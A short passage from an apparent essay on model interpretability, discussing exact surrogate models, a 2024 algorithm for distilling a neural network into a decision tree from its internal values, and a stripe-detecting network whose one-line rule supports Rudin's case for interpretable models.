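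Some networks also have an exact surrogate. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that can turn a network into a decision tree in polynomial time by using the network's internal values as well as its outputs. It assumes that the network has in effect learned a tree, and that simple weighted sums of its internal values show whether a case satisfies the conditions along each path. No one has shown that large image networks meet these assumptions. The stripe network has an exact surrogate, because the one-line rule about its bright-to-dark edge gives the same label for every picture without a tie. But this supports Rudin's argument, since anyone who has the rule no longer needs the scores it replaces.
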